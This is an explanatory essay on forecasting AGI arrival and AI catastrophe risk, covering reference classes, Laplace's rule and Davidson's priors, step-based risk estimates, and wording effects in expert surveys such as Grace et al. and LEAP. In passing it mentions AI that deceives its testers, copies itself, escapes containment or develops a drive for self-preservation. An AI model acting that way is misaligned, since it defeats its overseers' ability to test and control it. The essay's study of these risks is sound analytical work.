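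Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reviews a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for geopolitical events, usually less than a year ahead. An hour of training, partly on comparison classes, improved accuracy by 6% to 11%. When trained forecasters recorded which of the principles they had used, only the use of comparison classes was associated with significantly better forecasts. Kokotajlo wonders whether this is partly because questions with a good comparison class are easier.

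In all these successes, there were many similar cases and the forecasters found out how they had done. Kahneman and Tversky report that when people gave ranges they were 98% sure of, the truth typically fell outside them more than a quarter of the time. Weather forecasters' ranges for the next day's temperature, however, were about as reliable as they were meant to be. Weather forecasters see the same patterns repeatedly and learn the result the next day. Kahneman and Tversky called some other questions "essentially unique", such as when someone would find an effective cure for leukaemia. The arrival of AGI is more like the leukaemia question. In Tetlock's earlier research on political experts, which Kokotajlo also reviews, accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts five years ahead.

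Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem of choosing a reference class for someone making many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case.

### The classes people use for AI

Andreessen's comparison class, past technology scares, gives the lowest estimate of danger. None of the inventions that frightened people led to human extinction, so the base rate of extinction is zero. However, any such list would give the same result, because no one would be left to compile it after an extinction. The record is better evidence about disasters that leave survivors.

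Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which is mainly useful for estimating how quickly change will happen. The economic historian Paul David found that American factories took about four decades after the first power stations to get large productivity gains from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. AI might not follow this pattern, because it can perhaps help managers plan the reorganisation, which electricity couldn't do.

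Failed predictions about AI also suggest a long wait. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Experts have also misjudged how far AI has already come. Bostrom wrote in 1998 that AI had reached roughly insect-level intelligence in the 1970s, though he may have meant it loosely. The roboticist Hans Moravec also compared the machines of the late 1980s to insects. More recently, some people concluded that AI had just reached insect level and expected human level to follow once computers were powerful enough. Anyone who knew of the earlier comparisons had reason to distrust the new one unless it came with careful tests.

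Until AGI arrives, every prediction of its arrival whose date has passed will have failed, so a list of these predictions would look much the same ten years before AGI as a hundred years before. Sceptical predictions have failed too. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go, but it took nineteen.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, uses comparison cases that make sudden change seem more likely. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), he divides economic history into eras of roughly steady growth. The human economy doubled about every 250,000 years while people hunted and gathered, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after the industrial revolution. Growth became about 280 times faster in the first transition and 60 times faster in the second. Another jump in that range would cut the doubling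 time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Hanson thinks machine intelligence is a likely cause of such a jump. Two transitions are too few to show how often they happen, but they do show that a long period of steady growth can end abruptly.

The most alarming comparison cases are species that met a more capable one. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, calls the argument from such cases the second species argument. Humans control the fate of chimpanzees, and they probably helped drive the Neanderthals and many large mammals to extinction. Because humans are the more capable species in nearly all of these cases, the cases are not independent, and counting each lost species separately overstates the evidence. Some species, such as rats and pigeons, have also done well among humans. The most important difference from AI may be that no other species designed its rival or could test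 it first.

The comparisons with electricity, failed predictions and growth eras are mostly about how soon and how quickly AI will change things, while those with technology scares and displaced species are about how badly it could go. Someone could therefore accept Narayanan and Kapoor's timetable and still think the species comparison fits what comes at the end of it.

A comparison class can also stop fitting a case as the case changes. David Manheim, a superforecaster (a generalist with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts in tournaments), guesses in *Multitudinous outside views* that Hanson would compare AI with supposedly game-changing technologies that had not yet attracted much investment. That class may have been reasonable around 2020, but AI no longer belonged to it after investment in generative AI soared in 2023.

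### Seventy years without AGI

A rule due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace turns a record of failure into a probability. If something has succeeded s times in n tries, and you know nothing else about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (s + 1)/(n + 2). AI research is usually dated from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If each year since then counts as one try at building AGI, there have been 70 failures and no successes, so the chance for the next year is 1/72. The chance of failing for m more years is 71/72 × 72/73 and so on, which simplifies to 71/(71 + m). Therefore:

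chance of AGI within m years = m/(71 + m)

For ten years this is 10/81, or about 12%. For thirty it is about 30%.

Laplace's rule gives even odds of success on the first try. If each year counts as a try, the rule would have given AGI in 1956 a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. These estimates are too high to accept, given how long ambitious research takes. If each month counts as a try instead, the ten-year chance rises to 99%, although nothing about the world has changed.

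Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, repairs this by choosing the first-year chance from reference classes. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. By AGI he means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost. If the chance in the first year was 1/N, and the estimate then responds to failure as Laplace's does, the formula after 70 failed years becomes:

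chance of AGI within m years = m/(N + 69 + m)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Davidson prefers a first-year chance between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. At 1/300, the chance within ten years is 10/379, or 2.6%, which is less than a quarter of the figure Laplace's rule gives. The table applies the formula to the classes he used.

| Comparison class | Chance in the first year | Chance within ten years, after 70 failures |
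|---|---|---|
| None (Laplace's rule) | 1/2 | 12% |
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (conservative) to 1/50 (optimistic) | 2.6% to 7.8% |
| Potentially transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 5.6% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 4.8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | About 4% |

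Davidson considers the ambitious technologies the most relevant. He lists 11 successes with a median completion time of 75 years, and lowers his estimate because the list leaves out failures. The mathematical conjectures have the best data but resemble AGI least. He calls all these arguments fairly weak and says a reasonable person's numbers could differ from his by a factor of three or more.

The seventy years change the estimate little in this calculation. Someone who began at 1/300 has moved only to 1/370 for the coming year. In this model, a very low estimate comes mainly from having assumed, before anyone started, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. Critics may attribute their scepticism to decades of broken promises, but they would still need to defend that starting assumption separately.

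The estimate also depends on what counts as a try. Davidson put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 4% when he counted each calendar year as a try. The chance was 8% when he counted each 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers, because the field was growing unusually fast. It was 15% when he counted each 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system, partly because he gave weight to starting the count much later. His overall estimate was 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

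The starting date can matter just as much. People have tried to automate their work since ancient times, so someone could start counting in 5000 BC. With a first-year chance of 1/100, that would lower the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 0.22%. Davidson replies that a year in the ancient world produced far less technological progress than a year today. When he weights each year by its progress, the probability is 5%.

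He compares his method to the reasoning of someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received only a yearly note saying how many resources were going into AI research and that AGI had not arrived. The method deliberately leaves out any evidence about how close AI has come. In 2021 he thought this made its estimated probability of AGI in the next few years too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI. The evidence has since changed. For instance, the rise in Remote Labor Index scores is more probable if AGI is near than if it is a century away, though people can dispute by how much.

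Suppose all the evidence since 2021 is ten times more likely if AGI will arrive within ten years than if it won't. By Bayes' rule, the 2.6% estimate rises to about 21% and Laplace's 12% rises to about 58%. The starting estimate still makes a large difference, but debating 1956 is now less useful than debating whether that factor of ten should be 2 or 100 instead. Davidson has since turned to more specific questions, arguing at Forethought in September 2026 that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

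A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of Davidson's model, called the model useless because a "first trial" of AGI has no clear meaning and so can't be given a sensible probability. Davidson argues that using the model doesn't require believing in literal trials. It spreads probability over how much time or effort AGI might take, and he argues that his inputs affect the results far more than the mathematical form does. But those inputs are also judgments, so he reports a wide range of results.

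### Counting steps

A forecaster who has no suitable comparison cases may break the event into steps instead. If a catastrophe requires four independent events, each with a 50% chance, its probability is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. But suppose safety requires four independent safeguards to work, each with a 50% chance. Then the probability of safety is about 6%, and the probability of catastrophe is about 94%.

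Each forecaster's list has a default outcome, which is what happens if any item fails, though neither forecaster mentioned one and both used even odds throughout. The default is survival in Shermer's chain of contingencies and catastrophe in Yampolskiy's many routes to disaster. Kahneman and Tversky's building is like the list of safeguards, because everything must go right for it to open on time.

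The two answers move closer together if the items in each list depend on each other. Suppose the first item has a 50% chance of happening, and each later one has an 80% chance if those before it have happened. The list of steps then gives a 26% chance of catastrophe, and the list of safeguards gives 74%. If either all four items happen or none do, both lists give 50%. In practice, the items probably do depend on each other. A company careless enough to skip one safeguard will probably skip others, and an AI that can deceive its testers may also be able to copy itself.

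In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won, though one surprise does not prove that an estimate was wrong. But a candidate who has survived three stages has shown strengths that should raise his chances in the fourth, and Silver kept them at 50%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

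Joseph Carlsmith, then also at Open Philanthropy, handled dependence more carefully in 2021. He divided the route to an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. Multiplying these probabilities gave about 5%, and he later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Conditional probabilities account for dependence if people can judge them well, but when estimating the fifth of several unlikely things, it is hard to fully imagine that the first four have already happened.

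Whoever writes the list can also change the answer by dividing the steps more finely. Splitting "AI systems acquire harmful goals" into three parts adds no information, but if each part gets the same 50% that the whole step had, the total falls to a quarter of what it was. Each side can check its estimate by writing the other's list too. If someone's list of steps implies a 6% risk and their list of safeguards implies a 94% risk, they don't yet have a settled estimate.

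More steps do not always mean a later date, either. Davidson compared models in which AGI needed one, two or a hundred independent achievements, and set each so that AGI had about a 25% chance of arriving in its first century. The probability by 2036 was 4.2% with one achievement, 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. When a project needs many achievements, early failure is normal and is weak evidence of how many remain.

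### "No change" and "the trend continues"

People who say that things will probably go on as before may mean that the level will stay the same or that it will keep rising at the same rate. A commenter on Manheim's essay says that a base rate assumes no change, like the zeroth derivative in calculus, while a straight trend line corresponds to the first derivative.

The choice of comparison cases makes a large difference for AI. METR found in 2025 that the time horizon of leading AI systems, at a 50% success rate, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the best system now has a horizon of eight hours, the best system in two years will have a horizon of nearly 90 hours if the trend continues, and still eight if progress stops. Both forecasts need support. Anyone who expects eight hours has to explain why progress would stop, and anyone who expects 90 needs a reason to think that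 whatever drove the trend will last another two years.

A forecaster who uses Hanson's eras can expect the growth rate itself to jump, because it has jumped before. "No change in the level", "no change in the growth rate" and "no change in how growth rates behave" are all assumptions based on the past, but they lead to very different forecasts.

In Tetlock's earlier tournament, which ran from 1987 to 2003, simple extrapolations of trends beat all the human experts. The later discussion of the forecasting record covers how the two defaults have done on AI since 2022. Trends are less reliable over decades, as the failed projection of world population shows. A trend in test scores also doesn't directly measure danger. Predicting a catastrophe from a 90-hour horizon requires further claims about what goals the systems would have and who could stop them, and there are no trends to extrapolate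 for those claims.

### Objections to arguments from comparison cases

Yudkowsky complains of "reference class tennis", in which each side insists that its own outside view is correct. In a passage that Kokotajlo quotes, Yudkowsky accepts outside views for tasks like planning Christmas shopping, but writes that in many contexts "the outside view simply can't compete with a good theory". If it is unclear which past cases are similar, people have to think about causes to decide which similarities matter. He and Hanson argued over this at length in a debate described later.

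A dispute over comparison classes is often a dispute over theories, but people with bad theories also believe their theories are good. In Tetlock's research, the experts who explained everything by one big idea forecast worst, and they were confident. A theory that superintelligence will end the world should therefore earn trust by correctly predicting earlier events, and so should a theory that superintelligence is impossible or easy to control.

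Kokotajlo raised a different objection in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021). People had started to use the term for many other things, including loose analogies, trend lines, deference to experts and corrections for bias. He argued that the tournaments supported the use of comparison classes, and that people were citing that evidence for methods nobody had tested in the same way. He proposed dropping the term and naming the specific method instead. Defenders of the term replied that most of these methods are forms of statistical reasoning and that people still trust their own detailed models too much. Both points can be true, and his advice is easy to follow. "Most surveyed experts expect this after 2040" is easier to check than "the outside view says after 2040". The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* still defines the term in its original narrow sense.

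Manheim argues that choosing a reference class always depends on a model of the world. To predict how long Kim Jong Un will live, a demographer looks at North Korean men of his age, and a political scientist looks at dictators of small countries. Someone who focuses on his nuclear weapons may end up with a class containing only him. Manheim recommends consulting several models. When a reader complained that this doesn't show how to choose among them, he answered that in difficult cases, understanding the causes and then applying reference classes should work better than searching for a better class. As a forecaster, he predicted share prices from option prices and says he did far better than people who built their own models from past prices, but there is no such market for AI catastrophe.

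In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI extinction has no usable reference class. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact from physics and crater counts. AI extinction has no past cases and no accepted theory, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgment, and nobody can check their skill at predicting events that have never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on these probabilities.

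Kahneman and Tversky would probably agree that extinction from AI has no reference class, since they thought some questions were unique. It is less clear what follows, because if there is no base rate for extinction, there is none for safety either, and a government that ignores every estimate still has to decide whether to act. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make sense whether the risk is large or small. This works well for measures that impose little burden, such as reporting rules, but the choice between imposing a moratorium and ruling one out depends on whether the risk is above some level. Their argument is strongest against people who quote a precise figure, such as 7%, and treat it as a measurement.

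### Using several classes at once

Kokotajlo reports that superforecasters often combine reference classes. The method of averaging their estimates can matter as much as the choice of classes. Suppose two classes seem equally relevant, but one puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and the other at 30%. The ordinary average is about 15%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 2%. The ordinary average treats the classes as two possible states of the world, one of which is right, so it stays high as long as the worse one is plausible, whereas the geometric mean treats them more like two noisy measurements of the same quantity.

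The argument is then mainly about how much weight each class deserves. With an ordinary average, giving the 30% class a weight of only one in ten still produces about 3%. A sceptic who wants a much lower figure must explain why the alarming class deserves almost no weight, and showing that another class fits better is not enough. Likewise, someone who wants a figure near 30% must explain why the reassuring class deserves almost none.

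Kahneman and Tversky also proposed a way to combine the average of a comparison class with an expert's own judgment. If an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies and similar books sell 4,000 on average, the forecast should lie between the two, and the worse editors are at predicting sales, the closer it should be to 4,000. With a correlation of 0.6 between predictions and results, the forecast would be 8,800. Nobody knows that correlation for forecasts of AI decades ahead. Tetlock's results suggest it is low, which is a reason to move detailed scenarios of either kind a long way towards the average of whatever classes one accepts.

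The years without AGI can sometimes determine how much weight each starting rule gets. Davidson starts with several rules and reduces the weight of any that gave AGI a high chance of arriving by now. For example, Laplace's rule and the rule with a first-year chance of 1/300 could start with equal weight in 1956. Laplace's rule gave only a 1.4% chance of going seventy years without AGI, while the other gave 81%. After those seventy years, Laplace's rule keeps less than 2% of the weight, and the combined chance of AGI within ten years is about 2.8%. In this example, the choice between the two starting points hardly matters any more, even before one adds evidence about how capable AI has become.

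Comparison classes can't be tested directly on catastrophe, because every class that allows for human survival so far has passed the same test. But they differ on things people can observe sooner. If AI is like electricity, firms will take decades to reorganise around it even as the systems improve. If Hanson's eras are the better guide, world economic growth should eventually climb well above any rate in the industrial era. The species comparison is harder to test early, but it would deserve more weight if increasingly capable systems often escaped the control of people trying to contain them, and less if control became easier as the systems improved.

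## Expert surveys: how the wording of a question sets the default

One way to avoid choosing a comparison class is to ask the people who build AI what they expect and take the median answer. But few respondents have a date or probability ready. They work one out partly from the examples, units and options in the question, so its wording can set a default before anyone has argued for it.

### Every task or every job

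In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report what they believe is the largest survey of AI researchers. In October 2023 they collected answers from 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI venues in the previous year. They gave different questions to randomly chosen groups, both to keep the survey short and to test the effect of wording.

In aggregate, 1,714 respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines working without human help would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, 774 respondents gave, in aggregate, a 50% chance by 2116. The instructions for both questions were to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

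An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the survey's dates for the two are 69 years apart, so people can cite it to argue either that AI will overtake humans within a working lifetime or that it won't. By comparison, the all-tasks date had moved by only 13 years since the previous survey in 2022. The first survey in the series, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), had a similar gap. Its 352 respondents put full automation of labour 122 years away, more than sixty years after their date for all tasks.

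Grace and colleagues do not know why respondents gave later dates for automating all occupations than for automating all tasks. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate may well lead someone to give a later date for all of them. In a preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) added that people may associate occupations, but not tasks, with physical work, or may have answered about adoption rather than feasibility, despite the instructions.

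The forecasts also depended on whether respondents supplied years or probabilities. Half received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the years, while the other half received three time spans, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and supplied the probabilities. The 50% point for all tasks was twice as far off for people who started from the time spans, although a person with settled views would describe the same curve either way. The published date of 2047 gives the two versions equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate.

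| What respondents estimated | Years from 2023 to a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| All tasks, supplying years for given probabilities | 17 |
| All tasks, supplying probabilities for given time spans | 34 |
| All tasks, both versions combined | 24 |
| All occupations, both versions combined | 93 |

Grace and colleagues also asked respondents what fraction of the progress needed for human-level performance their own fields had made since they started working in them. Extrapolating from that rate gave a median of 19 years, close to the answer for tasks and far from the answer for occupations. This is some reason to prefer the earlier date, though the extrapolation assumes that the remaining progress will be no harder than the progress so far.

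The questions about an intelligence explosion produced another gap. In one version, respondents read an argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. When asked directly how likely a dramatic speed-up was within two years of machines surpassing people at every task, the median respondent said 20%. Part of the difference comes from the shorter period. But the first version also gave respondents only an argument for the speed-up, and it claimed that the speed-up "could" happen, which is easier to agree with than a prediction that it will.

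Estimates of extinction risk were steadier. Across several wordings, the median probability that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 5% or 10%. When asked about AI advances in general, 47% of respondents gave a chance above 10%, compared with 51% when asked only about people's inability to control AI, even though losing control is just one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction. That four-point difference between randomly assigned groups could be chance. All these questions asked for a percentage, so their agreement can't show how asking for one affects the answers.

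### One in twenty or one in fifteen million

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) noticed a much larger wording effect in the report it introduced. The institute had run a forecasting tournament for experts and superforecasters in 2022 and had also surveyed the public. When asked for a percentage, the public gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100. When asked instead for odds of 1 in some number, after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, they gave a median of 1 in 15 million.

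Since 5% is 1 in 20, the estimates differ by a factor of 750,000, which is enough to reverse almost any decision. Price's very crude upper bound on acceptable risk was 1 in 10 million. The public's answer in odds falls within that limit, but its answer in percentages is 500,000 times higher than the limit.

The likely explanation is anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen or have in mind. Most percentages people see are between 1 and 99, so someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely but possible may write 1% or 5% to mean "small". Compared with the odds of a lightning strike, 1 in 20 no longer looks small, and the same person may give a much lower probability.

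The lower figure is not good evidence of the public's real opinion. If a 1-in-15-million chance of extinction over 78 years stayed constant, humanity could expect to last more than a billion years, while a typical mammal species lasts about a million. Few people who gave that answer can have meant that humans, even with nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, are a thousand times safer than other mammals. More likely, most people have no stable number in mind for events this rare and come up with one in response to either format.

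The test changed the format and the examples together, so it doesn't show which mattered more. Commenters on the announcement suggested repeating it with the same examples in both formats, or with common events such as coin flips alongside the rare ones. They also asked whether experts would be as easily swayed. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, speaking personally, was surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be weaker in the tournament. The employee's reasons were that most of the experts had thought about the risks before and that superforecasters are used to probabilities. This is plausible, but a much weaker effect could still be very large. If changing the format lowered experts' estimates by a factor of only 1,000, a 5% risk would become 1 in 20,000.

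Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, acknowledged in *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low. He still thought they were worth recording, because people who argue about policy already rely on unstated estimates, and they can disagree with a published number.

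Anyone who cites a median of 5% from AI researchers as a reason for precautions should want to know whether the same researchers would accept "1 in 20" when they saw it beside other risks. Critics who call the 5% an artefact of the question's wording also lack evidence, since nobody has shown that experts would give a much lower figure if asked for odds.

### What counts as slow progress

The Forecasting Research Institute later started a survey that relies less on single questions about the distant future. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel, known as LEAP, of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public also answer. The surveys began in June 2025 and are due to run monthly until 2028.

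Most of LEAP's questions have answers that somebody can look up later, such as what share of US electricity AI will use in 2030 (the median expert said 7%). For many quantities, panellists give low, middle and high estimates, and they write down their reasons. Some questions come from the panel itself. In one survey, the organisers asked what AI's main cognitive limitations were, and they turned the most common replies into forecasting questions for the next survey.

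A question can set a default even when its answer can later be checked. The median expert expected generative AI to help with 18% of US work hours by 2030. The question gave the current level as 2%, a figure from an early version of a study whose later version implies about 4.1%. The forecast was therefore nine times the level panellists saw, but a little over four times the revised estimate. Panellists who made their forecasts by multiplying the current level might have given a higher figure if they had seen the revised estimate.

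The main dispute was over a broader question, which described three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It can review the research on almost any topic as well as a capable PhD student, but it rarely finds new, workable solutions to hard problems. Robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher, though more slowly than most people. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outperforms every software engineer, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer. The "moderate" scenario lies between these two.

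One critic complained in November 2025 that the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress and that the survey offered no option for less. Someone who expected AI to stall had to choose a description that the critic considered close to AGI. The critic also noted that users of the forecasting site Metaculus, who tend to expect rapid AI progress, did not expect such household robots until mid-2032.

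One of LEAP's authors replied that panellists had to choose the scenario "best matching" their views, so an outcome slower than the slow scenario would still count as slow. They added that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, and that more options would have made the survey longer and the answers more careless. The reply explains how to count a forecast of no progress but doesn't address the label. Calling one level of progress "slow" suggests that normal progress is faster, and a panellist with no firm view may choose the middle option because it seems sensible. Repeating the question with a fourth, slower scenario would show how much this matters.

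Murphy and colleagues made the confusion worse in their summary by describing the slow scenario as one in which progress would "plateau at close-to-current levels". A reader of the summary would think the experts had considered a plateau, but the experts had read about AI doing half of all day-long freelance software jobs.

The critic also found that the first version of the report had presented 23% and 28% as the average expert's probabilities for the rapid and slow scenarios, when the panellists had actually predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. Organisers can reward accurate answers to a question like that even though no official statistic will ever show which scenario came true. But a predicted vote share is not a probability. A candidate whom pollsters expect to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election. Suppose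 one panellist is sure that AI in 2030 will be hard to classify and that 30% of the panel will call it rapid. Another thinks there is a 30% chance of a transformation so obvious that everyone will call it rapid, and a 70% chance that nobody will. Both might answer 30%, although the first considers an obvious transformation impossible.

After a second critic raised the same point, the institute corrected the report in December 2025. The report now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to say the rapid scenario fits best. The numbers are the same, but people can no longer quote them as the chance of rapid progress.

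By December 2026, AI had gone beyond parts of the slow scenario four years early. The best agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The slow scenario left real scientific breakthroughs almost entirely to human-run laboratories, but an OpenAI system had by then produced the machine-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that Lance Fortnow recounts. Physical abilities were further behind, and driverless cars still could not go everywhere a human driver can, as the slow scenario assumed. These results count against the critic's expectation of slower progress, but they don't make the question better, because a survey should let people state a view clearly even if it later turns out to be wrong.

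### Asking in stages

Researchers who rely on expert judgment in other fields have developed procedures to limit such effects. The oldest well-known one is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation began developing in the 1950s. Each expert first answers alone and gives reasons. An organiser then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and arguments, and the experts can revise their answers. This continues for a set number of rounds or until the answers stop changing. Anonymity makes it easier for experts to change their minds and harder for a famous panellist to dominate. But answers can also converge because people dislike being far from the group, so agreement isn't proof that anyone found a good argument.

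The IDEA protocol, whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", puts more effort into finding out what people think the question means. For an unknown quantity, it usually works like this:

1. Each expert privately gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess, and finally states how confident they are that the truth lies within the range. Giving the extremes first makes it less likely that they will cling to their first guess.
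2. The experts see one another's answers without names and discuss the differences, with a facilitator's help.
3. Each expert privately gives a second set of estimates, which need not agree with anyone else's.
4. The facilitator combines the second set, often by taking a simple average.

The discussion step might have helped with the survey of AI researchers. If one respondent had predicted full automation in 2045 and another in 2150, they could have found out that the first meant when machines would be able to do the work and the second meant when hospitals would dismiss their surgeons. They could then have made forecasts about the same event, even if they still disagreed about the date.

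Roger Cooke, a mathematician based in the Netherlands, developed a method that gives some experts more weight than others. Experts first answer test questions from their own field whose answers the organiser knows or soon will. For each question, they give a low value that they think the truth has only a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a high value that they think it has only a 5% chance of exceeding. The truth should therefore fall between the low and high values about nine times in ten. An expert whose ranges were this reliable would capture four or fewer of ten answers only about once in 7,000 attempts. Cooke's method scores experts on this reliability and on how narrow their ranges are, then multiplies the two scores to get a weight. Experts who fall below a minimum for reliability get no weight.

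Judging experts by their accuracy on test questions is appealing in a dispute where both sides claim the better experts, but suitable questions are hard to find. Organisers could use next year's benchmark scores or data-centre spending, and LEAP's checkable forecasts will eventually produce such a record. But a person who predicts benchmark scores well may have no special insight into whether a superintelligent system would obey people.

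These procedures work best on errors that differ from person to person, which tend to cancel out in an average. If every expert sees the same misleading example or the same low baseline, their answers may all shift in the same direction, and the average will shift with them. Discussion helps only if somebody notices the problem. An organiser who wants to detect the effect has to give different versions of the question to different people at random, as Grace and colleagues did.

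### Separating evidence from ignorance

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks asking for a single probability is part of the problem. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), he borrows two terms from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics. "Belief" in an outcome is the strength of the evidence for it. "Plausibility" is one minus the strength of the evidence against it, and the gap between the two measures ignorance.

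He illustrates this with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Two sides are blank, so at most four can have a star, and the Plausibility is 4/6. If you assume the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the probability is 1/3.

For an AI catastrophe, an expert would divide 100% into evidence for, evidence against and ignorance. Suppose the answer is 5% for, 45% against and 50% unknown. Belief is then 5% and Plausibility is 55%. Lohn calculates the probability from the known part alone:

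probability = evidence for ÷ (evidence for + evidence against) = 5 ÷ 50 = 10%

Someone who instead split the unknown half evenly between the two outcomes would get 30%. Both calculations use the same evidence and differ only in the default they apply to the unknown half.

Belief and Plausibility also correspond roughly to the two ways of assigning the burden of proof. A person who wants evidence of danger before restricting AI will look at the 5%, while a person who wants evidence of safety before allowing it will look at the 55%. If the threshold for restricting AI were 20%, the first would allow it and the second would restrict it, even though they agree on the evidence. An expert who reports only "10%" gives neither of them the figure they need.

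Lohn applies the idea to a study, described in the next section, in which a sceptical group put the risk at 0.1% and a worried group put it at 25%. In principle, both groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%. The sceptics would reach their figure with 49.95% evidence against catastrophe and 50% ignorance, and the worried group would reach theirs with 0.15% evidence against and 99.8% ignorance. They would then disagree only about how strong the case for safety was and how much remained unknown. Lohn does not claim that the groups thought this. The groups' stated reasons suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for catastrophe, but nobody asked the questions that would distinguish between these two explanations.

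The distinction also changes how to combine experts' estimates. Suppose two experts have independent evidence and are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe. The chance that both lack good grounds is 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%, so their combined Belief is 32%. If the remainder is instead evidence against catastrophe, they agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20, or 3%, agree on safety with 68%, and contradict each other with the remaining 29%. One standard rule discards the contradiction and rescales the rest, which gives 3 ÷ 71, or about 4%. Another treats the contradiction as ignorance, which leaves Belief at 3% and raises Plausibility to 32%. The same two estimates can therefore lead to 32% or 4%, depending on whether the experts meant the remainder as ignorance or as evidence against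 catastrophe.

Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking experts for the probability of an event, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. This takes little effort and would make it harder for either side to present a lack of evidence as support. Lohn acknowledges that different rules for combining experts' answers can give strange and conflicting results, and that the rules above do not apply to experts who have read the same articles. People also have less practice estimating the strength of evidence than estimating probabilities, so their answers could be less accurate.

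Another weakness is that the wording of the new questions may also affect the answers. People asked "How strong is the evidence?" may answer between 1% and 99% for the same reason that the public put extinction at 5%. Few people would write down the 0.05% in Lohn's example unprompted. Somebody should repeat the test with odds before anyone relies on the answers.

### What experts have in mind when they answer

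Some disagreements would remain even if every question were neutral, because respondents have different pictures of what AI is. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 academics, engineers and AI safety researchers about common objections to worrying about AI. Their answers tended to fall into two groups. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and was more likely to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that others exaggerated the risks. The other group saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. The first group would naturally compare AI to software and the second to a rival species, so they start the survey with different priors.

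The wording of the statements mattered here too. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If everyone responded to both statements, at least a fifth agreed with both. The two views are consistent, since a risk can deserve attention and still be exaggerated. But a campaigner could quote the 77% alone to suggest a consensus for the worried side, or the 43% alone to give a very different impression of the same people.

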